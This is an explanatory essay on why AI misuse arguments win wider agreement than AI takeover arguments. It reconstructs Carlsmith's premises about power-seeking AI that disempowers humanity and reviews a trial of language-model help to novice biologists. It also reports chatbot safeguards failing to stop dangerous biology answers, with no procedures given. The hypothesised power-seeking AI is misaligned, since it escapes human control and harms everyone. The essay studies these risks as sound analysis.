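# Why AI risk arguments with fewer premises win wider agreement, and whether that makes them more credible

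## Background: two kinds of AI risk argument and the people they must persuade

People who want governments to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) give several reasons, some of which require a listener to believe much more than others. Suppose a legislator hears two of these reasons from different visitors. The first visitor tells her that criminals and terrorists will use AI systems to do things they could not do before, such as making a biological weapon. The second tells her that companies may build AI systems that escape human control and take power for themselves. She finds the first visitor easier to believe because she already knows that criminals exist and adopt new tools, whereas she has seen machines with their own plans only in films.

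Some real legislators react differently. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari calls for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. But the imagined legislator's reaction is common enough among people who doubt the grander forecasts that advocates have to decide how to respond. An argument with fewer premises has fewer places to go wrong. But people also accept claims because they are familiar, which doesn't make the claims more likely to be true. When an argument wins wide agreement, it can be hard to tell which of these is the reason.

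### Some terms

A premise is a claim that an argument needs to support its conclusion. For example, "The library closes at five; it is now six; so the library is shut" has two premises and a conclusion.

An argument is valid when its conclusion cannot be false while all its premises are true. "Every bus on this street goes to the station; the 14 is a bus on this street; so the 14 goes to the station" is valid. If the 14 really goes to the airport, one of the premises is false, but the argument is still valid. A valid argument whose premises are all true is sound.

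A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks it is slightly more likely than not to rain tomorrow might have a credence of 0.6 that it will.

A conjunctive argument needs all its premises to be true. For example, you will catch your flight if the taxi turns up and the motorway is clear, but miss it if either goes wrong. A disjunctive argument offers several routes to its conclusion, and any one is enough. A burglar can come in by the door or the cellar window, so locking the door does not keep him out. Real arguments usually mix the two because each route has its own requirements, just as the burglar can use the cellar window only if it is open and he fits through it.

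### The two arguments

The misuse uplift argument is that AI materially increases malicious people's ability to cause serious harm, for instance by guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen, and that governments should therefore act to reduce that increase or limit the damage.

The takeover argument is that companies may well build very capable AI systems with goals of their own, and that such systems could gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Its conclusion is that governments should act before those systems exist.

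Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find much the same pair in the literature on human extinction, though they group accidents with misuse. They note that the scenario in which AI systems pursue their own goals typically assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that perform well across a wide range of tasks, as people do. The misuse uplift argument doesn't assume AGI, so someone who thinks AGI will never arrive can still accept it.

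### Three ways to doubt AGI

An AGI sceptic is someone who doubts that AGI is near, that it is a coherent concept, or that it is the right basis for policy. People often hold these doubts together, but different evidence bears on each.

Doubt about timing is a matter of degree. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of the case for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) cite a 2023 survey in which published AI researchers gave a 50% chance of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047. They also cite users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who in January 2024 expected human-level AI in 2032. Both figures are old and the two questions were worded differently, but they show how much informed guesses can differ. Someone who expects such AI in 2070 can agree with every step of the takeover argument and still think that a legislature has more urgent business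 this year. Fast progress in AI ought to make that person see the issue as more urgent.

An argument that relies on AI reaching human-level general intelligence may not persuade someone who doubts the concept. Such a person thinks general intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more or less of, so the question of when AI will reach the human level has no clear answer. A related worry is how the vocabulary affects lawmaking. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) responds to President Trump's proposal at the United Nations to rename frontier AI "super intelligence", and argues that such terms distort people's understanding and direct public concern at the wrong things.

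It is unclear how much the conceptual doubt weakens the takeover argument. Bales and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't require a unified notion of general intelligence, only that systems become very good at the various tasks that help in gaining power. They suggest "supercapability" as a better word. Showing that "superintelligence" is a muddled concept therefore doesn't show that nobody will build a supercapable system, or that such a system would be safe.

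Doubt about policy is the claim that forecasts of this kind should not guide what governments do, whatever one thinks of AGI itself. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor press it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025. A probability can rest on a record of similar past events, as a car insurer's does, or on an exact model, as a poker player's does. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe offers neither, so that the numbers people quote are personal judgements, and these often differ by orders of magnitude. They add a political objection: a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone could think AGI perfectly coherent and five years away and still agree with all of this. (A legislature that does nothing has also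 taken a gamble, though, so throwing out the forecasts does not by itself tell it what to do.)

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The same essay is the best-known statement of all three doubts, but its title is easy to misread. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the phrase to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe treating it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

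The prediction depends on a chain of steps, each with its own limit on speed. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt the products, and the rest of society slowly adapts to them. Electric dynamos were in wide use for nearly 40 years before they showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign whole buildings around the production line. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect transformative effects over decades, even if the methods themselves improve in jumps.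 They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent and propose to talk about capability and power instead, where power is the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The worry then has two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and powerful systems slip out of control. People who accept the takeover argument tend to think the first step can't be prevented, so they work on the second by trying to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first, with auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and tight limits on what each system can access. This looks like the main disagreement between the two camps, and a better definition of "intelligence" would not resolve it.

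They also call catastrophic misalignment (an AI system causing disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user) a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the question.

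Narayanan and Kapoor refuse the label "AI skeptics". In a guide to the essay, published in September 2025 on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that their view could count as sceptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble. Narayanan repeated the point in an interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. The guide also mentions a joint statement in preparation with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario written from the opposite worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they do not doubt AI, but they are AGI sceptics in the sense used here, because they doubt AGI as a concept and as a guide to policy. *At a glance*, an index of their essays, includes one titled "AGI is not a milestone".

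In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of slow effects on jobs but not their calm about danger. Their reply in May, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, separated the two matters. It argued that jobs change slowly because organisations do, but that slow diffusion offers no protection against attackers, who need not wait for any organisation to adopt AI. The danger depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. They agreed outright that AI poses misuse risks. In 2025 they had been more dismissive, writing that bioterrorism was no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

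In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote given at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round speeds up the next. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had presented the thesis as holding even if AI began to improve itself, and conceded only in a footnote that this would make them more likely to be wrong. In the keynote, the condition is part of the main claim. Narayanan still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, so the revision is modest, but it narrows the gap between him and people who expect self-improvement soon.

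### Sound, accepted, or enough to act on

When the legislator says that the misuse uplift argument is easier to accept, she is describing her own reaction. Whether the argument is sound and how she should vote are separate questions. People often confuse the three, partly because they use the word "convincing" for all of them.

Soundness depends on both the premises and the reasoning, and sceptics' arguments have to meet the same standard as everyone else's. Swoboda and colleagues apply this standard to the complaint that talk of existential risk is a distraction. They set out the argument as follows: such talk has certain effects, including more hype and investment in AI; if it has those effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today; therefore, it distracts from those harms. The argument is valid, but its premises are doubtful. They find no evidence that the talk caused the investment,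 which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply, and they add that extra money could pay for work on both present and future problems. Nobody can directly check premises about systems that do not exist yet, so in practice we have to judge a claim's credibility, meaning how well the evidence supports it, regardless of who accepts it.

Assent is acceptance by a person or a group for any reason, even a poor one. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people found it disappointing. They thought this was strange, since their prediction that AI's effects would be slow never depended on models ceasing to improve. Those readers had come to agree with the essay's conclusion for a reason that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

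People can also agree with less of an argument than they seem to. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a critic of the takeover story grants that people could use AI to design deadly new viruses. An advocate might count him as agreeing with the misuse uplift argument, which claims that AI increases this risk. But he adds that the risk is just as real without AI, and if that is true, AI has not increased it.

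Whether an argument justifies a measure depends on the measure as well as the argument. Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" that AI helps attackers. Thompson thinks this supports extraordinary regulation, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as better screening of synthetic biology orders or security testing for hospitals and power grids. They want a stronger justification for a measure the more it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens people not directly responsible, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

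A person can also think the takeover argument is probably wrong and still support a precaution because of it, if the precaution takes little money or effort. Bales and colleagues describe some theorists who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely but still want to reduce the chance of one. A person can even support a measure while rejecting the argument its main backers rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency requirements, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures both camps already want. They wrote that, as of May 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of them.

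## Writing out the argument and finding its unstated premises

The misuse uplift argument can be stated in one sentence: AI makes malicious people more able to cause serious harm, so governments should act. The takeover argument usually takes a chapter to state. This difference in length is weak evidence that the takeover argument assumes more, because people leave out premises they find obvious, and the longer argument may just have fewer premises left out. A fair comparison requires writing out both arguments in full.

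### How to write out an argument

Suppose an office manager says, "There have been burglaries in this street, so we should buy a better lock." Writing out her argument takes five steps.

1. State the conclusion exactly. Hers is that the office should buy a better lock, which is a different claim from "burglars will break in".
2. List the premises she gave. There is only one, about the burglaries.
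3. Add whatever the argument still needs to be valid. Burglars might try this office, they would come through the door, the present lock would not stop them, a better lock would, and the lock is worth its price.
4. Mark each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.
5. Note who rejects each premise, and why. A colleague might point out that every burglar so far has come in by a window.

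Adding the missing premises takes judgement. Adding "if there have been burglaries in this street, we should buy a better lock" makes her argument valid, but only repeats what she said. A critic might add something too strong, such as "burglars will certainly break in this year", which is easy to refute and not needed for her argument. The right additions are the weakest claims that close the gap, and it helps to ask whether she would accept them.

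The five kinds of premise come from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). A fact is about how things are or have been, and a forecast is about how they will be. A causal claim is about whether one thing causes or prevents another. A definition fixes what a word covers, and a value judgement is about whether something is good or bad. The marks show what might settle a dispute. People can check a fact, wait to see whether a forecast comes true, and test a causal claim by experiment. If they disagree about a value, more data probably won't help, and they may have to bargain.

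Koçak and colleagues used large language models to do something close to the first four steps on 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third combined their summaries. Working in the same way, the models then identified each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and marked each premise as stated or implicit. They found 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and identified at least one needed but unstated premise for 76% of them.

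Guests left out less than 10% of their facts and forecasts, but about a third of their causal claims, 40% of their definitions and 42.5% of their value judgements. Someone looking for the missing premises in an argument about AI should therefore look first for unstated value judgements and definitions.

The method has limits. The models supplied implicit premises on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent, so they may have attributed to a muddled guest a premise he never held. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they checked the arguments against the summaries, not the interviews, so they would not have caught errors in the summaries. All the guests came from one podcast, whose host chose them. Koçak and colleagues did not try to judge whether any premise is true.

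### Carlsmith's takeover argument

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote out the takeover argument in unusual detail for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The conclusion that Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines is that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By this he means, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. In plain words, his six premises are:

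1. By 2070, people will be able to build, at a price they can afford, AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, military strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that model accurately what gaining power over people would lead to.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in ways nobody intended than to build systems that would do so but look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
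4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

To judge each premise after the first, a reader has to assume the earlier ones are true. Someone who doubts that anyone will be able to build these systems by 2070 still has to suppose that someone will be able to when judging whether people would want to build them.

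Most of the six claims are forecasts. The claim about difficulty is closer to a causal claim, since it concerns what the available methods of training AI systems tend to produce. The final claim combines a definition with a value judgement. Carlsmith doubts it least, but someone who expected AI systems to run the world well could reject it.

Sceptics who doubt the timing of AGI will reject the date in the first premise, but those who doubt the concept of AGI have less to object to, because general intelligence doesn't appear in any of the six premises. The main doubt about incentives, which Carlsmith raises himself, is that collections of specialised systems might do most of the useful work without together amounting to a planner that understands power.

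Yann LeCun, a machine learning researcher and one of Fridman's guests, disputes two other premises. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his interview, he thinks better AI systems will be more controllable, just as better jet engines are safer. This view counts against Carlsmith's claim about difficulty. He also thinks that if some systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. If he is right, even very damaging misbehaviour need not end in permanent disempowerment.

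Rejecting a premise defeats the argument, but the conclusion could still be true. Carlsmith points out, for example, that somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

Carlsmith's argument also ends at the catastrophe and leaves open what to do about it. The policy form of the takeover argument concludes that governments should act before such systems exist, so it needs at least two more premises: that something governments can do now would lower the risk, and that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks. But it can rely on a weaker claim than Carlsmith's conclusion, because a legislature only has to believe that the chance of catastrophe is high enough to be worth reducing, not that the catastrophe will happen.

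### The misuse uplift argument

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a well-known version of the misuse argument. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes him as worrying that AI gives added intelligence to malicious people of average ability. If many such people have an easy way to kill millions, he expects one of them to do it sooner or later. He adds that AI could let people who already have expertise do more damage.

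There are already two arguments here, one about amateurs and one about experts, and evidence about amateurs may not apply to experts at all. "AI" is also ambiguous, because it can mean chatbots or models designed for biological research. According to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting, the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy thinks chatbots such as Claude have so far had a relatively limited effect on the risk, though this could change as the specialized biological models develop. An advocate who doesn't say which people and which systems she means can win agreement to one argument and then use that agreement to support another.

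The claim about harm needs the same care. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also don't assume that AGI will arrive, but they insist on separate explanations for how a disaster starts, how it spreads, why attempts to stop it fail and why recovery fails. An advocate who moves from "serious harm" to "extinction" therefore needs several more premises.

Suppose the argument is about chatbots helping untrained people carry out an attack that kills many people but doesn't threaten the species. To get from "AI can help with this" to "AI makes such an attack materially more likely", it needs roughly the following premises.

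1. Intent: some people want to cause mass harm and would try it if they could.
2. Access: those people can get hold of a capable enough system.
3. Bottleneck: what stops them at present is mainly a lack of knowledge that AI can supply, and not a lack of practical skill, materials or money.
4. Other sources: they could not get the same help from search engines, books or other people.
5. Safeguards: the developer's attempts to make the system refuse will not stop them.
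6. Defences: neither will anything else that stands in their way, such as suppliers' checks, the police or the public health system.

That makes six, the same number as Carlsmith's, before adding the two policy premises that both arguments need. But the misuse argument has an advantage that the list doesn't show, because its premises don't have to hold every time. If the harm is large enough, the safeguards and defences only have to fail to stop one person.

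The evidence for intent is mixed. David Manheim, who runs a research association concerned with long-term survival, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people don't want to do it, and those who do rarely have the biological training. According to the misuse argument, AI could supply the skills they lack. The rarity of past attacks doesn't refute this, but it suggests that few people may be waiting for such help. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. According to enikos.gr, recent suspicious requests seem to have come from state laboratories rather than the untrained amateurs the argument usually concerns.

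The argument looks stronger on safeguards. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies obtained detailed and dangerous answers from several products on the market. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, thought the safeguards a company added after his test were insufficient. As experts, however, the testers knew what to ask and could tell a good answer from a bad one. Their experience shows that safeguards can fail, but it is much weaker evidence of what an amateur could do with the answers.

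The premise about defences tends to get the least attention. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports the research organisation RAND's view that no single safeguard can prevent misuse, and that countries need several layers: restricted access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. People usually cite such lists as things to build, but wherever some of the layers already work, the misuse argument needs the premise that an attacker would get past them.

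Some sceptics reject the misuse argument as well as the takeover argument. The reconstruction of LeCun's interview by Koçak and colleagues includes three premises about biological and chemical weapons: that a language model gives no meaningful help with them beyond what search engines and libraries already offer, that building them takes real-world expertise a language model can't provide, and that even states don't use biological weapons, because they would struggle to protect their own populations and because of international bans. The first two deny the misuse argument's premises about other sources and the bottleneck, and the third at least challenges its premise about intent. The third is the weakest, since a lone attacker may not care who else gets hurt or what treaties say. An advocate who dropped the takeover argument to win over LeCun would find that he disputes about half of the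 premises she needs instead.

### Testing a hidden premise in the laboratory

The claim that AI supplies something an amateur lacks and can't get elsewhere is causal, so an experiment can test it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, but 76 had AI tools blocked, while the other 77 could use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

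The researchers built most of the other hidden premises into the study's design. They gave the second group access to models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. They also provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and paid participants to attend. The study therefore tested whether a language model helps a novice at the laboratory bench more than the internet already does.

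Access to language models didn't seem to help on the main outcome, completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed them, against five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, the only task that enough people completed for the researchers to check.

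But the trial was too small to provide much evidence about an outcome this rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they got, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The other measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis that they designed after seeing the data, they estimated that language models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have slightly reduced success or more than doubled it, but something in between is most likely. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in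 molecular biology?*, the trial team took the result as some assurance that there was no large effect, which seems about right for those models and users.

Tests on a computer gave a different impression. Language models had begun to beat biology experts on benchmarks, but nobody knew whether this would help a novice in a laboratory, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and has a researcher among the trial's senior authors. Scale AI found that novices with language models consistently outperformed novices with only the internet on computer-based biosecurity tasks. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, leading experts scored 22%, novices with AI help 28%, and the latest models working alone 55 to 61%. The novices' involvement seems to have lowered the models' scores.

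These results count against LeCun's claim that language models add nothing meaningful to search engines, at least for work done on a screen. The trial fits much better with his other claim, that practical expertise is a barrier a language model can't remove.

Better models may not help novices much if the participants failed because they lacked skill that comes only with practice, but they will help if the problem was bad advice from the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that their advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. So part of the barrier that the trial found may already be shrinking, though it would take another trial to find out whether novices can succeed with the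 more accurate advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier.

The developers' statements support both sides. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the models do help, though an advocate might quote it as an admission. It is also consistent with the trial, whose wide interval can't rule out substantial help either. In April 2026 the three companies replied to the experts who had obtained dangerous answers, saying that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks. This is LeCun's point about search engines, but the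 companies have an obvious interest in making it.

### Why the number of premises is a poor measure

It was convenient that both arguments came to six, but it means very little. Anyone can join two premises with "and" to make one, or split one into two. Carlsmith does the former in an appendix, where he restates his argument in three premises:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build the AI systems in question at a price they can afford.
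2. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
3. Deployed systems of the power-seeking kind will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe.

The last premise now covers the enormous damage, its growth into permanent disempowerment and the judgement that this would be a catastrophe. The argument no longer states the claim about incentives, but still depends on it. Carlsmith notes that without strong incentives a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy, so a reader now has to allow for incentives when judging how hard the safe systems are to build. He gives probabilities for both versions and gets about the same overall figure. He also warns that compressing an argument into very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can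 hide how many things have to be true together. The one-sentence version of the misuse argument is an example.

Even a consistent way of counting premises doesn't help much. The lines of argument that Koçak and colleagues extracted had between 1 and 15 premises, with a median of 5. Pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average, against 5.47 for optimistic and 5.33 for neutral ones. This doesn't show that pessimists have to assume more, because they differ from optimists by less than half a premise, and "pessimistic" here covers worries about jobs and friendships as well as about extinction. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue more fully, in which case the higher count might be a sign of care. Individual cases vary far more than the averages. LeCun's optimistic argument has fifteen premises, divided among three separate routes to his conclusion.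 Roman Yampolskiy, who told Fridman that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, used eight.

The counts also depend on who or what does the counting. When the two doctoral students first checked the models' work, in November 2025, the models had extracted 109 lines of argument from thirty summaries. Koçak and colleagues then revised the method and got 200 from the same summaries, and the reviewers were happier with the results. One reviewer also noticed that the models had treated a claim of Andrew Ng's about inequality as a premise, while the reviewer had listed it as a conclusion, and thought that two human readers might easily differ in the same way.

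A better measure is the number of separately disputed claims. A claim counts if someone in the audience rejects it and settling the other disputes would not settle this one. Joining two premises with "and" doesn't reduce the number, because a listener who rejected either premise still rejects that half. Splitting a premise doesn't increase the number unless someone accepts one part and rejects the other.

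Koçak and colleagues use a similar test to compare two speakers, asking whether agreement on one point would remove their disagreement on another. They find seven points of conflict between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Four of these would disappear if they agreed on whether AI capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, which leaves three separate disputes.

An argument has no single score on this measure, because different audiences dispute different premises. LeCun disputes at least two of the misuse argument's hidden premises, and three if his remark about states counts. Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that AI poses misuse risks, so the main open question with them is whether defenders can keep up, followed by what governments should do. They may also have few separate disputes with the takeover argument. Their view that people can limit how much power AI systems get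 bears on both the enormous damage and the permanent disempowerment, so these may be one dispute. If so, the misuse argument's advantage with them comes less from having fewer disputed claims than from their rejecting those claims less firmly.

The measure also doesn't show whether the undisputed claims are true. In a companion study to the laboratory trial, biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) predicted that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with language models. These forecasters might well have accepted the premise that AI helps amateurs with lab work without disputing it.

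## Calculating what each additional premise costs

Someone judging an argument needs to know which premises are disputed and how much each dispute matters. A premise she thinks is 95% likely hardly weakens the argument, while one she thinks is 40% likely reduces its strength by more than half. The calculation is mostly multiplication, but choosing the numbers is hard, and people who agree about the arithmetic still disagree about whether the usual way of choosing them makes an AI catastrophe look too unlikely.

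### The chain rule

Suppose a traveller catches her flight only if the taxi turns up and the motorway is clear. The taxi turns up on 90 mornings out of 100, and the motorway is clear on two thirds of those 90. Both go right on 60 mornings. With A for the taxi and B for the motorway, the sum is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6

P(B given A) is the conditional probability of B, meaning the share of the A mornings on which B is also true. Mathematicians define it as P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying both sides of that definition by P(A) produces the formula. To add a third premise C, treat "A and B" as a single claim and use the formula again:

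P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule, and it works for any number of premises.

A conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts. The taxi turns up on every morning when everything goes right, so mornings when everything goes right can't outnumber mornings when the taxi turns up. Each new premise multiplies the conjunction's probability by the probability of that premise given the earlier ones, which is at most 1. A premise with a conditional probability of 0.95 reduces the total by 5%, and one with 0.4 reduces it by 60%.

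How much a single premise lowers the probability that all the premises are true depends on the order in which they are considered, though the total reduction does not. If two premises are nearly always both true or both false, whichever comes first accounts for almost all of their combined reduction, and the second adds little. So it makes little sense to ask how much a premise lowers the probability without saying which others the listener has already granted.

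### Carlsmith's figures

Carlsmith gave a credence for each of his six premises, supposing each time that the earlier ones were true. Superforecasters working with the company Good Judgment later did the same, and Carlsmith reported their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise, in brief | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
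|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%. The two premises he put at 40% lower the result most. On the difficulty of building safe systems, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems and the threat of lawsuits and regulation to deter companies from deploying doubtful systems. On disempowerment, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) falls far short of humans losing practically all their power.

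Carlsmith's 5% estimate is not very stable. When he used low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. By May 2022 it had risen to over 10%. Because the six credences are multiplied together, moderate changes to each can change the result a lot. Raising the first five by ten points each and the last to 100% would have turned 5% into nearly 13%.

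The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure, yet their final estimate was about 25 times lower than his. Their doubts were about what happens once advanced AI systems exist. An advocate who knew only their final estimate might try to persuade them that AI is advancing quickly, which they already believed. They also gave only 40% to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that this is largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record may not help much.

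### A floor for the conclusion

The 5% is the probability that all six premises are true. The conclusion could be true without some of them, so its probability is at least 5%. Carlsmith calls such estimates lower bounds and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises, such as one caused by a system deployed by accident.

This matters when people use a low product to dismiss a conclusion. A product of 5% gives a reason to think the conclusion is at least 5% likely. It gives no reason to think the conclusion is at most 5% likely, unless there is also a reason to think the other ways for it to come true are few or improbable. (It is a floor only for someone who holds those credences, of course. If the credences are too high, so is the floor.)

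The chain rule needs conditional credences, which can be hard to estimate. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied a bound that doesn't need them. In *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995), the philosopher Dorothy Edgington introduces it with a story about a student called John. A notice says that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. John meets Bright hurrying the other way, infers that Dullard is lecturing, and goes to the pub. The notice might be wrong and Bright might be lying, so John can't be certain of either premise. How sure can he be of his conclusion?

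The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus its probability. Adams's result is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Someone who is 99% sure of each of two premises should therefore be at least 98% sure of the conclusion. With five premises at 0.95, the uncertainties of 0.05 add up to 0.25, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with the first proof, in 1966.

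To see why, suppose a plan needs five things, and each fails on 5 mornings out of 100. The plan then fails on at most 25 mornings, and on fewer if two failures share a morning. Likewise, if each of a valid argument's five premises has a 5% chance of being false, the conclusion has at least a 75% chance of being true. Multiplying the premises' probabilities would give 77%, but only if the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely.

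Extra premises weaken this guarantee, but they don't necessarily make the conclusion less likely. If each premise has a probability of 0.95, the conclusion's probability is between 0.90 and 1 with two premises, and between 0.70 and 1 with six. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study how this range widens in several forms of argument. With enough premises, the guarantee disappears. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket is very likely to lose, but the conclusion that every ticket will lose is almost certainly false.

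Adams's bound also gives no guarantee when large doubts about a few premises push the total uncertainty above 1. The uncertainties of Carlsmith's six premises sum to 2.15. The bound is therefore useful mainly for arguments whose premises a listener already finds nearly certain.

The bound applies only if the argument is valid, which is a good reason to look for unstated premises before calculating anything. In one of Edgington's examples, you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, so you should be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. In another, the three play in a tennis tournament where everyone plays everyone. You can be 90% sure that Mary will beat John and 80% sure that John will beat Sue, yet think Mary has no chance against Sue, because a player who beats John can still lose to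 someone John beats. An argument that states two premises and omits a third it needs may likewise give little support to its conclusion, even if readers are highly confident in both stated premises.

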